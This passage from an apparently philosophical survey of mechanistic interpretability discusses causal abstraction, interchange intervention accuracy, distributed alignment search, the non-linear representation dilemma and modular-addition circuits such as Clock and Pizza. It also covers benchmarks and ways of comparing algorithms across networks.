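*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which lets researchers compare how well these units perform on the same tasks. The tasks cover indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, and the benchmark has separate tracks for finding circuits and for finding variables.

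The circuit track avoids choosing one circuit size. Each method produces circuits $C_k$ that contain a share $k$ of the network's connections, from 0.1% to 100%, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness $f$ of each. It then calculates two scores:

$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$

A high CPR means that the method finds the parts that help the model do the task. A low CMD means that the circuits behave like the whole model, including the effects of parts that make it do worse. For example, leaving out the negative name movers could make a circuit better than the model at naming "Mary", which would improve CPR but worsen CMD.

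The best methods either estimated each connection's effect from the network's sensitivity to small changes or trained a mask to decide which connections to keep. This track compares ways of choosing among parts that are usually heads and whole layers of neurons, so its results don't show whether heads or features make better circuits.

The variable track is more relevant to that question. A method has to locate a given variable, such as a quantity in a proposed algorithm, in the model's activations. The test is to change the variable there and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. A supervised method, which searches for directions that pass this kind of test, did best. Latents from sparse autoencoders did no better than the ordinary coordinates of the activation vectors. (Mueller and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, in the same loose sense as in *Sparse Feature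 Circuits*.)

The result is a serious problem for the idea that sparse autoencoders find the variables we need without supervision. It is less damaging to features as such, since the winning method also searches for directions. That method has the advantage of being given the variable to find, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to produce a single dictionary that serves every purpose.

A later competition on the same benchmark improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable effects both worked well for finding circuits. Methods with nonlinear functions did substantially better at finding variables. If that advantage reflects how the models work, a variable may not correspond to any single direction, and a latent, which has only one direction, could at best approximate it. But a more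 flexible function can also fit a variable that the network doesn't use, so a higher score is not by itself evidence of a better description.

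## Algorithm variables and causal abstraction

One algorithm for subject-verb agreement is to find the number of the subject, carry it to the verb and pick the matching form. A network contains only parameters and activations, so anyone who claims it uses this algorithm has to say which activations count as "the subject is plural" and show that the network works that way. Most researchers do this with causal abstraction, a relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern gave an influential definition of this relation in 2019.

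### Intervening and translating

A causal model consists of variables and functions that compute each variable from others, so both a network and an algorithm can be one. Causal abstraction requires a mapping $\tau$ that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a mapping $\omega$ that translates interventions in the same direction. With $N$ for the network and $A$ for the algorithm, the core requirement in Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, is

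$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$

for every intervention $i$ that has a translation. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and run the algorithm. The two must agree. Without any intervention, the equation says only that the network and the algorithm match on ordinary inputs. The interventions extend the match to Woodward's questions about what would have happened otherwise.

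Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that they built by hand. It receives four objects and has to decide whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in one respect: either both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. In the network, two neurons handle the first pair:

$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$

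Both activations are zero if the objects are the same, and one is positive if they differ. The mapping therefore assigns "same" to equal activations and "different" to unequal ones, so (5, 0) and (0, 2) both have the value "different".

Here each algorithm variable has its own neurons, but this is rarely true in trained networks. Researchers therefore allow the mapping to have two parts. An invertible function first converts a layer's activations to new coordinates, and a rule then matches values of those coordinates to values of the variable. A simple choice of function is a rotation, which allows a variable to lie along a direction that combines many neurons.

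### Interchange interventions and how to learn a mapping

Checking every possible intervention is impractical, so researchers usually test a sample of swaps. Each test uses a base input $b$ and a source input $s$. The researcher patches the activations that are supposed to hold the variable $V$ from a run on $s$ into a run on $b$. The algorithm gets the same treatment: it runs on $b$, but with the value that $V$ has for $s$. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the two outputs agree:

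$\text{IIA} = \dfrac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\, N(b_j \mid h \leftarrow h(s_j)) = A(b_j \mid V \leftarrow V(s_j)) \,\big]$

$\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. $h$ is the relevant part of the activations, and the network's output is its most likely answer. IIA thus extends activation patching with a prediction of what the output should be.

Where should one look for $V$? Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from an earlier team that included Geiger, learns the location from examples:

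1. Choose an algorithm, a layer and the number of coordinates $k$ that will hold the variable.
2. Start with some rotation $W$ of the layer's activation vectors.
3. Rotate the vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$ from the base and source runs, replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector, and rotate back.
4. Let the network continue from the new vector and compare its output with the algorithm's.
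5. Adjust $W$ to make the algorithm's output more likely, leaving the network's own parameters alone, and repeat with other pairs of inputs.

If $K$ is the matrix that keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and $I$ is the identity matrix, the new vector in step 3 is

$h' = W^{T}\big(K\,W h_s + (I - K)\,W h_b\big)$

The researcher then measures IIA on pairs not used in training. We knew the mapping in advance in the hand-built example, but DAS searches for one under which the algorithm fits. The meaning of a high score therefore depends on how freely DAS can search.

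### The parity of a sum

A hypothetical network reads three whole numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and outputs whether their total is even. One of its layers holds the sum $S = x + y$, which later layers combine with $z$. For the input (1, 2, 3), $S$ is 3 and the total is 6, so the output is "even". For (4, 5, 6), $S$ is 9 and the total is 15, so the output is "odd". If we copy $S$ from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3), $S$ becomes 9 while $z$ stays at 3. The total is now 12, and the network outputs "even".

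Suppose one algorithm computes $S$, adds $z$ and checks whether the total is even. It predicts "even" for this swap, because 12 is even. Another algorithm keeps only the parity of $S$ (whether it is odd or even) and checks whether $z$ has the same parity. Both 9 and 3 are odd, so it also predicts "even". The two algorithms agree on every other swap as well, because the answer depends only on the two parities. A researcher would test both algorithms by swapping the same activations, since the activations that hold $S$ also determine its parity. Both algorithms therefore have an IIA of 100%.

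(The swap above is weak evidence for either algorithm, because the answer was already "even". An algorithm that ignored $S$ would have predicted it too. Swapping in $S = 8$ from (4, 4, 6) makes the total 11 and the answer "odd", which shows that $S$ matters.)

Only the parity of $S$ is proportional to the answer. The exact sum is enough for the answer but not required, because with $z$ at 3, any other odd value of $S$ would also have led to "even". So "S is odd" screens off "S is 9". To compare more candidates, suppose the swaps use each value of $S$ from 2 to 9 equally often while $z$ stays at 3. For each variable, the table gives the best IIA an algorithm using it could have and its proportionality on Gebharter and Eronen's joint-entropy measure.

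| Variable in the algorithm | Best possible IIA | Proportionality to the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact value of S | 100% | 0.33 |
| Remainder when dividing S by 4 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Parity of S | 100% | 1 |
| Whether S is above 5 | 50% | 0 |

IIA rules out the last variable, which loses the information that matters. It gives the other three the same score, although they contain very different amounts of surplus detail.

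### Enough but not required

The example follows a general pattern:

1. Suppose an algorithm has an IIA of 100% over all pairs of inputs, and $V$ has the same value for two source inputs.
2. The algorithm's output after a swap depends on the source only through the value of $V$. It therefore predicts the same output whichever of the two sources we use.
3. Since IIA is 100%, the network gives that output in both cases.
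4. The other differences between the two sets of swapped activations therefore make no difference to the output. This is Woodward's conditional irrelevance, so with the rest of the run held fixed, $V$ is enough for the output.
5. None of these steps would fail if $V$ had more values than necessary. In the extreme case, we can take the "algorithm" to be the network itself and map every activation to itself. Every intervention then has the same result in both, which makes the network a perfect abstraction of itself.
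6. So full fidelity does not establish that the detail in $V$ is required.

Causal abstraction thus rules out algorithms that omit or misstate anything their interventions would reveal, but it doesn't limit how detailed an algorithm can be. Woodward's account has had the same gap since he dropped the clause against surplus detail.

Even step 4 is limited, because IIA covers only activations that some input produces and usually considers only the most likely answer. If one way of realising $V$ gives the answer a probability of 95% and another gives it 55%, IIA counts the two as equal.

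### Preferring the simplest algorithm

A natural fix is to choose the simplest algorithm among those with full IIA. If the simplest algorithm is the one whose variable has the fewest values, this selects parity over the exact sum. Fang and Zhang's rule applies the same idea by choosing the coarsest variable that still has a definite effect.

The repair works less well when we compare whole algorithms. The simplest algorithm that gives the right answers goes from $x$, $y$ and $z$ to "even" or "odd" in a single step. It has no internal variables to swap, so no swap can count against it. Proportionality doesn't help here, because it concerns how finely to describe an intermediate variable, and the question is whether to mention one at all.

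A simple algorithm may also need a complicated mapping. If the network stores $S$ as a position along one direction, a linear function can read off the sum. But parity alternates along that direction, so no single threshold separates the odd sums from the even ones. Parity has fewer values than the sum but needs a more complex rule to read it, so which variable counts as simpler depends on whether we compare the number of values or the complexity of the rule. DAS hides this conflict because a swap copies the whole position along the direction, without requiring the researcher to write down the rule.

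Real networks also seldom reach an IIA of 100%, so the theory includes approximate abstraction, which allows some disagreement between network and algorithm. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that performs the matching task correctly except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, but the plain algorithm, which fits only approximately, may be the better explanation. It lets us say that the network misrepresents the two objects as the same, and simpler algorithms may be more useful for prediction in general.

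This seems right for one exception out of thousands of cases. But with an IIA of 90%, it is unclear whether the remaining 10% are mistakes or evidence for a different algorithm. To decide, we would need to know how much loss of accuracy a given gain in simplicity justifies, and neither causal abstraction nor proportionality specifies this.

### Mappings that fit almost any algorithm

So far, the problem has been that several true descriptions pass the same test. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that false ones can pass too if the mapping is flexible enough. They prove that a suitable invertible mapping exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task under five conditions:

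- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always lead to different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

In outline, the reason is that the activations identify the input. An unrestricted function can therefore work like a lookup table that lists, for each input, the values that the algorithm's variables should have. After a swap, it can convert the result into activations that make the rest of the network give the predicted answer, since such activations exist. The mapping does the work that the test was supposed to find in the network. (The proof covers only activations that come from actual inputs or from swaps between them, which is also what researchers test in practice.)

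A proof that such a mapping exists doesn't show that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. They compared three kinds of mapping: single neurons, rotations as in DAS, and nonlinear functions implemented as invertible neural networks of varying size.

One experiment used the matching task and a small network with three layers of 16 neurons, which was over 99% accurate. Conclusions about where the network holds the algorithm's variables depended on the kind of mapping. For the algorithm that compares each pair separately, rotations gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which would suggest that the network no longer keeps the two comparisons apart by then. Nonlinear mappings gave a nearly perfect IIA in every layer. The most complex mapping reached an IIA of over 80% even on an untrained network with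 random parameters.

They also returned to sentences like "John gave a drink to", where the model should supply the other person's name. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest never learned the task, yet nonlinear mappings fitted the algorithm to models of every size, and fitted it perfectly to untrained models.

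In the largest model, the ability appeared only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex mapping had a nearly perfect IIA from the beginning of training onward. Rotations came close to a perfect IIA only once the model had finished training. Nonlinear mappings of intermediate complexity succeeded earlier, and the mapping needed for a perfect IIA became simpler during training.

An untrained model doesn't carry out an algorithm for identifying indirect objects, so a perfect score there must come from the mapping. A useful control is to repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network. If the copy scores as high as the trained network, the score is no evidence about what training produced. Rotations do better on this control but don't pass it completely, since earlier studies sometimes found above-chance scores on random models with simpler mappings too.

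Some algorithms still aligned poorly with the network. One candidate for the matching task copies the first object into a variable and computes the answer from there, and its IIA stayed at around 50% with all three kinds of mapping. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their nonlinear mappings, because the network's activations do seem to contain the object's identity. In practice, then, "any algorithm" means any algorithm for which one can train a large enough mapping.

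Franklin-Hall's argument against Woodward relied on a permissive notion of a variable, and this theorem relies on an equally permissive notion of a mapping. A variable that combines red targets, food and tickling summarizes real causes of pecking, although badly. But a nonlinear mapping can add its own computation during the test, so its success may not reflect any cause in the network.

The usual response is to allow only linear mappings. This is partly justified, because later layers can easily use information that a linear function can extract. But it may exclude variables that the network actually uses. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear form, although they knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because linear mappings may miss information that the network uses,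 while unrestricted mappings make the test trivial.

Restricting the mapping also does nothing about surplus detail. In the parity example, both algorithms have full IIA with a plain rotation.

### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations fit a network when the mappings are simple. They trained networks small enough to check nearly every possible explanation. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

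Even a function this simple has many possible algorithms. For example, one can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or one can check for each of the two permitted combinations separately. With AND, OR and negation, there are 56 formulas for XOR that are shallow enough to fit the network. The researchers approached the question from both directions:

- **Algorithm first.** They took two of the algorithms and searched the network's neurons for each intermediate variable. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, and both algorithms had some.
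- **Circuit first.** They listed the subsets of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own and found 85. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, which makes 45,543 explanations in total.

Then they repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five neurons. The median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search and from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one reading of its circuits. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

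These totals somewhat exaggerate the conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network can hold the same value in two places, so both explanations may be true. The result that both algorithms fit perfectly is harder to dismiss, because their intermediate steps differ.

The experiment also counts against the simplicity condition, because preferring smaller circuits didn't leave a single explanation. The researchers also ask why one extra node should be a reason to reject an entirely different account of what the network does. Proportionality would not have settled the choice between the two algorithms either, since one intermediate gate isn't usually a more detailed version of another.

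Méloux and colleagues suggest that having so many explanations may not matter if the purpose is to predict or control the network, because several explanations can serve that purpose equally well. Those who want to know how the network really works need stricter criteria. The researchers recommend requiring several kinds of evidence and a causal justification for every part that an explanation leaves out.

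### Implementing an algorithm and explaining with it

Geiger and colleagues accept Sutter's theorem. Hilary Putnam and John Searle made similar arguments decades ago, claiming that, on a naive definition of computation, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. The theorem shows that requiring the system to have the right causal structure, which had looked like a solution, isn't enough if we can redescribe the system however we like.

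They still keep the permissive definition of *implementing* an algorithm. If a suitable mapping exists, the algorithm correctly describes how to control the network. We can change one of its variables, leave the others alone and get the predicted output, even if the required changes to the activations are bizarre. An interventionist who cares only about control and counterfactual questions has no grounds to object.

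But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. Their example of a bizarre implementation is a circuit for the matching task that compares the first pair and also computes the final answer directly from all four objects, without comparing the second pair. We can calculate the missing comparison from the first comparison and the final answer, so the circuit implements the obvious algorithm. But to set the first comparison to "different" in this circuit, we have to replace both a value and the function that computes the answer.

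They think we are reluctant to explain the circuit's success by the obvious algorithm because we usually expect a good explanation to let us predict how a system will behave on untested inputs or after further training. Suppose a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces. If the child is using the obvious algorithm and can distinguish an arrow pointing up from one pointing down, we can expect success with arrows too. A mapping that works only on the examples used to find it doesn't support such a prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others as evidence that other mappings can support such predictions. Huang and others used variables found with linear mappings to predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar variants of a task.

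This reply is a good answer to mappings that work like lookup tables. The theorem does not ensure that its mappings work on new inputs, and the control with untrained models is less worrying if the score collapses when the task changes slightly. The reply also does not require a choice between linear and nonlinear mappings in advance. Its proponents expect the appropriate restriction to differ between kinds of system and task.

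(One of their arguments is weaker. They point out that even multi-layered invertible networks failed to learn the required mappings. That is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but not of the name task, where such mappings had a perfect score on new sentences from the same dataset.)

However, generalisation and proportionality can favour different variables. In the parity example, both algorithms make the same correct predictions for new numbers. But if someone retrains the network to output whether the total is divisible by 3, only the algorithm with the exact sum gives us a reason to expect quick progress, because the network already holds the information it needs. The more detailed variable is therefore better for predicting behaviour after further training, while the coarser one is better for explaining why the network answered "even".

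Proportionality demands something beyond causal abstraction, though Geiger and colleagues also say it is hard to see what more one could demand if the aim is to explain one precisely defined behaviour of one network. The exact sum and its parity give equal control over the answer, but only the parity leaves out differences that don't affect the answer.

### Testing the measures of fidelity

If fidelity is at least necessary for a good explanation, researchers need a reliable way to measure it. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than thirty measures on ten systems with known explanations. The systems included a gas of simulated particles, for which the correct explanation is a gas law, and an old microprocessor simulated down to its transistors. For each system, they also prepared explanations that were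 wrong in a known way. A good measure should show almost no error for the correct explanation and a clear error for the wrong ones.

Measures that only compare outputs or look for correlations were unreliable. Measures based on causal abstraction did best overall, but IIA detected only two of six failures designed to be subtle. It checks the output but not the variables in between, and it doesn't test the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out.

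The researchers propose a replacement, the causal abstraction error:

$\text{CAE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\, D\big( A(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(\nu)),\; \tau(N(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(\mu))) \big) \big]$

Here $N$ is the detailed system, $\nu$ is a random intervention on the explanation's variables, $\mu$ is a matching intervention on the system, and $D$ measures how far apart the resulting values of the variables $Y$ are. Usually many detailed states match the same value, and one version of the measure picks among them at random, so it tests conditional irrelevance fairly directly. The measure also disturbs the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant, to check that they are.

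The new measure detected all six failures. Without the disturbances, it missed two of them, one of which involved a hidden common cause outside the explanation. About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the wrong explanations. Errors that show up only on rare inputs take longer to find, roughly in proportion to how rare they are.

These results are encouraging, but the researchers constructed all the mappings by hand. A learned mapping could be gerrymandered to pass, and they acknowledge that their measure doesn't rule this out. They also leave parsimony and the choice of level to future work. For example, the exact sum and its parity would both have zero error, so the error alone can't determine which level to use.

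A fidelity score also depends on which interventions are used to measure it. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, examined simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The best version kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. It agreed with the original network 99% of the time when each of these neurons had a 10% chance of being included in a swap, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A claim of high fidelity therefore means little unless the researcher reports how large the swaps were.

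Chance is another source of error. By a standard formula that Asiaee uses, estimating IIA to within $\varepsilon$ with 95% confidence takes up to

$n = \dfrac{\ln 40}{2\varepsilon^2}$

swaps, which is 738 for a margin of five percentage points. This assumes that the researcher fixes the number in advance. Checking the results along the way and stopping when they look good requires wider margins, and Asiaee provides methods for that case.

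Running more swaps of the same kind does not correct for a poor selection of inputs. In the parity example, if every base and source input had an odd value of $S$, an algorithm that computed its output from $z$ alone would have an IIA of 100%, however many swaps a researcher ran.

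## The same algorithm in different networks

Two networks that start training from different random parameters end up with different parameters, even if they learn from the same data and give the same answers. This suggests another argument for describing networks by their algorithms:

1. Networks with different parameters carry out the same algorithm for a task.
2. The differences between them don't affect their behaviour on that task.
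3. An explanation should omit whatever makes no difference to the thing it explains.
4. If we omit those differences, what remains is the algorithm.
5. So the algorithm is the right level at which to explain the behaviour.

Premise 1 is a claim of multiple realizability. It is closely related to what interpretability researchers call the universality hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Their standard test case is modular addition, because the networks that learn it are small enough to reverse-engineer.

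### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition keeps only the remainder of a sum after division by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 12 it works like a clock, so 7 + 8 is 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible pairs with a modulus of 113. It soon memorised those pairs, but its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

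They found that the trained network treats numbers as angles. With a modulus of 12, one step around the circle is 30 degrees, and the method works like this:

1. Turn 7 into 210 degrees and 8 into 240 degrees.
2. Add the angles to get 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees.
3. Read off the number at 90 degrees, which is 3.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and adds angles with identities such as

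$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$

where $w$ is the size of one step. It then gives every possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.

With one circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbors. When the answer is 3, it scores 1, while 2 and 4 each score 0.87. The network therefore adds up the scores from several circles with different step sizes, or frequencies. On a second circle with steps of 150 degrees, 2 and 4 each score −0.87, for a total of 0. The right answer then totals 2, and the best wrong answers, 1 and 5, each total 1.

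Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies, and a weighted sum of their scores accounted for 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, whereas removing all the others slightly improved it. This is good evidence that the circles cause the answers.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the method to other operations, such as applying one rearrangement of five objects after another. The network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Adding angles is a special case, because a matrix can represent a rotation. The researchers found this method in networks with different architectures, but which matrices a network learned, how many, and in what order varied between training runs. The equivalent in modular addition would be networks learning different frequencies.

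Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the evidence supports only weak universality, in which networks share general principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. Even this claim was soon in doubt, because Stander and others examined networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found a different kind of circuit, as McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*.

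### Adding the vectors instead

Networks also learn to do modular addition in more than one way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, used a modulus of 59 and compared a standard transformer with one whose attention weights were constant. They concluded that the standard transformer uses an algorithm they called Clock, which adds angles, and that the other uses one they called Pizza.

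Pizza starts with the same circle but adds the two positions as vectors, like arrows placed end to end. The arrows for 7 and 8 point to 210 and 240 degrees, so their sum points halfway between, to 225 degrees. Doubling that gives 450 degrees, and the answer is again 3. For 7 and 2, the sum points to 135 degrees, which doubles to 270 degrees, the position of 9. (The networks average the vectors instead of adding them, which changes only the length.)

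The sum for 7 and 8 has a length of 1.93, because the two arrows point in nearly the same direction. For 7 and 2 the length is only 0.52. This matters because Pizza's score for an answer $c$ is

$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)| \, \cos(w(a+b-c))$

The first factor is half the length of the vector sum, and the second is the Clock score. On a single circle, the two methods compare as follows.

| Inputs | Right answer | Length of the vector sum | Clock score | Pizza score |
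| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 and 8 | 3 | 1.93 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 and 10 | 3 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 7 and 2 | 9 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 7 and 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row the arrows cancel out, so this circle can't distinguish 8 from any other answer. Extra circles help, because numbers opposite each other on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted their Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. The Clock network was 100% accurate with three. On a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the Pizza network's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

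Whether these are two algorithms or one depends on how finely we describe them. Both put the numbers on circles, combine their positions and pick the answer that fits best. They differ only in how they combine the positions. The shared description is enough to explain why a network outputs 3, provided that the network has enough circles. But 7 + 8 and 5 + 10 have the same total, so to explain why a Pizza network is more confident about the first, we also have to mention the length of the vector sum.

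### One algorithm after all?

McCracken and colleagues argue that, at a more abstract level, all these networks share an algorithm, which is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 3 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the two sets have only one number in common.

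The exact method requires a modulus that splits into factors with no common divisor, so it does not work for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that the networks replace the exact sets with approximate ones. A neuron is active when the answer belongs to a group of numbers near each other on one of the circles. Together, the groups for several frequencies identify the right answer.

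Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their experiments with Clock, Pizza and simpler networks fitted this well. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings are an exception, since they learn every available frequency. In the networks without attention, the researchers could replace the neurons with fitted sine waves and keep accuracy at 100%.

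All of this is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' work. McCracken and colleagues accept that Clock and Pizza circuits could be two ways of carrying out their abstract algorithm, so they have mainly chosen a coarser grain. They compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, which explores a network of connected points one step further out at a time and is the same algorithm whether a program stores the points in a linked list or a queue.

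A later paper from much of the same team, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), disputes the finer distinction too. The researchers examined groups of neurons with the same frequency in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed a flat disc, as vector addition predicts, rather than the circle that adding angles would have produced. The two architectures showed the same similarity in hundreds of further networks, and the researchers conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

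They also report that activity in the Clock network depends on the difference between the two inputs. This is hard to reconcile with Zhong and colleagues' finding that the Clock network's logits for the right answer did not clearly depend on that difference. Perhaps the dependence is strong in the neurons but weak in the logits.

How a network combines its inputs matters even if Zhong and colleagues misidentified the Clock network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together. These networks keep both positions separate in the first layer, and their outputs do not show this dependence on the difference. The researchers place them in the same broad family because projecting the richer representation onto fewer dimensions can produce the disc. But explaining a network's confidence still requires specifying whether it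 adds the vectors or keeps them separate.

The circles themselves are not in dispute. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies of modular addition in which they appear.

### How language models represent numbers

Language models trained on ordinary text also seem to represent numbers with waves. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues compared the input embeddings of numbers in eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight. They cite Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that language models place numbers on a helix (a spiral) and add them with trigonometric operations. If so, something like the circular method is useful well beyond toy networks.

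But similar waves don't guarantee a similar algorithm. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model it examined and in word vectors made by older methods. The same waves appear in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text.

A wave with a period of 10 suggests that a model represents the last digit. To test this, Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text, then tried to read the last digit from the embeddings with a linear classifier. The transformer scored 85 on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, did no better than guessing, although its wave was stronger than the transformer's.

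A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an embedding is a single number, and for the numbers 0 to 9 it is

$e(n) = r + Bm$

where $r$ is 1 if $n$ is odd and 0 if it is even, and $m$ is $n$ divided by 2, rounded down. The odd numbers' average is always 1 higher than the even numbers' average, which produces a wave with a period of 2. If $B$ is 0.01, the even numbers lie between 0 and 0.04 and the odd ones between 1 and 1.04, so a threshold separates them. If $B$ is 1, the even numbers lie between 0 and 4 and the odd ones between 1 and 5, and no threshold works.

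The transformer and the LSTM are alike if we describe only their waves, but they differ in whether a linear function can recover the digit. Fu and colleagues warn that earlier studies, including Nanda and colleagues', inferred too much from waves. That criticism applies less to Nanda and colleagues, because they also removed the frequencies and measured the effect on the answers. Fu and colleagues' classifier doesn't show whether the transformer uses the digit it represents.

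### Comparing models without knowing their algorithms

For language tasks, researchers have mostly had to find the circuit in each model and compare the results by hand. Merullo and others found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 use the same circuit to complete "John gave a drink to" with the other person's name. Tigges and others found a consistent circuit for this task across Pythia models of different sizes, but it differed from GPT-2's and had more components in the larger models.

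Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require anyone to state the algorithm. They count two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare models A and B, the test works as follows:

1. Make a variant of A by altering parts outside its circuit. The variant should still use A's algorithm.
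2. Measure how well linear functions can convert A's activations into the variant's and back, and do the same for A and B.
3. Record whether A is closer to its own variant than to B.
4. Repeat this with many variants, and with the roles of A and B reversed.

If $q$ is the share of comparisons in which a model is closer to its own variant, the score, which they call congruity, is

$1 - |2q - 1|$

It is 1 if the other model is closer half the time, and 0 if a model is always closer to its own variant.

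They first tried the test on networks with known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count the numbers. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score seems to reflect degrees of similarity. On the task with John's drink, the score averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two model families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with the earlier circuit studies.

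The agreement is encouraging, but models in the same family also share an architecture and training data, which could make their activations similar even if they use different algorithms. The test also requires knowing which parts are outside the circuit, so researchers still have to find the circuit first.

### Having the same algorithm is not enough

Multiple realizability doesn't establish conditional irrelevance, so premise 1 doesn't support premise 2. Imagine two networks that add angles modulo 12, one with steps of 30 degrees and the other with steps of 150 degrees. They use the same algorithm, and both answer 3 to 7 + 8. But the next-highest-scoring answers are 2 and 4 in the first network and 8 and 10 in the second. The step size is irrelevant to the answer once we know the network adds angles correctly, yet it determines which mistakes are most likely if a little noise disturbs the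 scores. IIA would miss this difference because it usually counts only the top answer.

Whether two networks have the same algorithm also depends on how much detail the description includes:

| Description of the network | Networks that fit it |
| --- | --- |
| It adds correctly modulo the given number | Every network that learned the task |
| It narrows down the answer with several frequencies | All the kinds that McCracken and colleagues studied, if they are right |
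| It adds the two vectors on each circle | Pizza networks, and Clock networks too according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| It uses the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found | Few networks apart from theirs |

Different networks share each of the first three descriptions, so the argument would support all three as the right level. In Sun and Toneva's theory, whether two networks implement the same algorithm depends on the level of description. Only one network implements an algorithm described in as much detail as the network itself, but every network that does the task implements an algorithm described only by its inputs and outputs. Sun and Toneva argue that a notion of equivalence fails if it ignores the level of description.

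A more basic doubt is whether other networks matter at all. The explanation of why this network answered 3 depends on its own parameters and activations, and would be the same if nobody had ever trained another network. A defender of the argument could reply that we could change this network's parameters too. With a different random initialization, it would have had different parameters and still answered 3, so the exact parameters aren't required for the answer.

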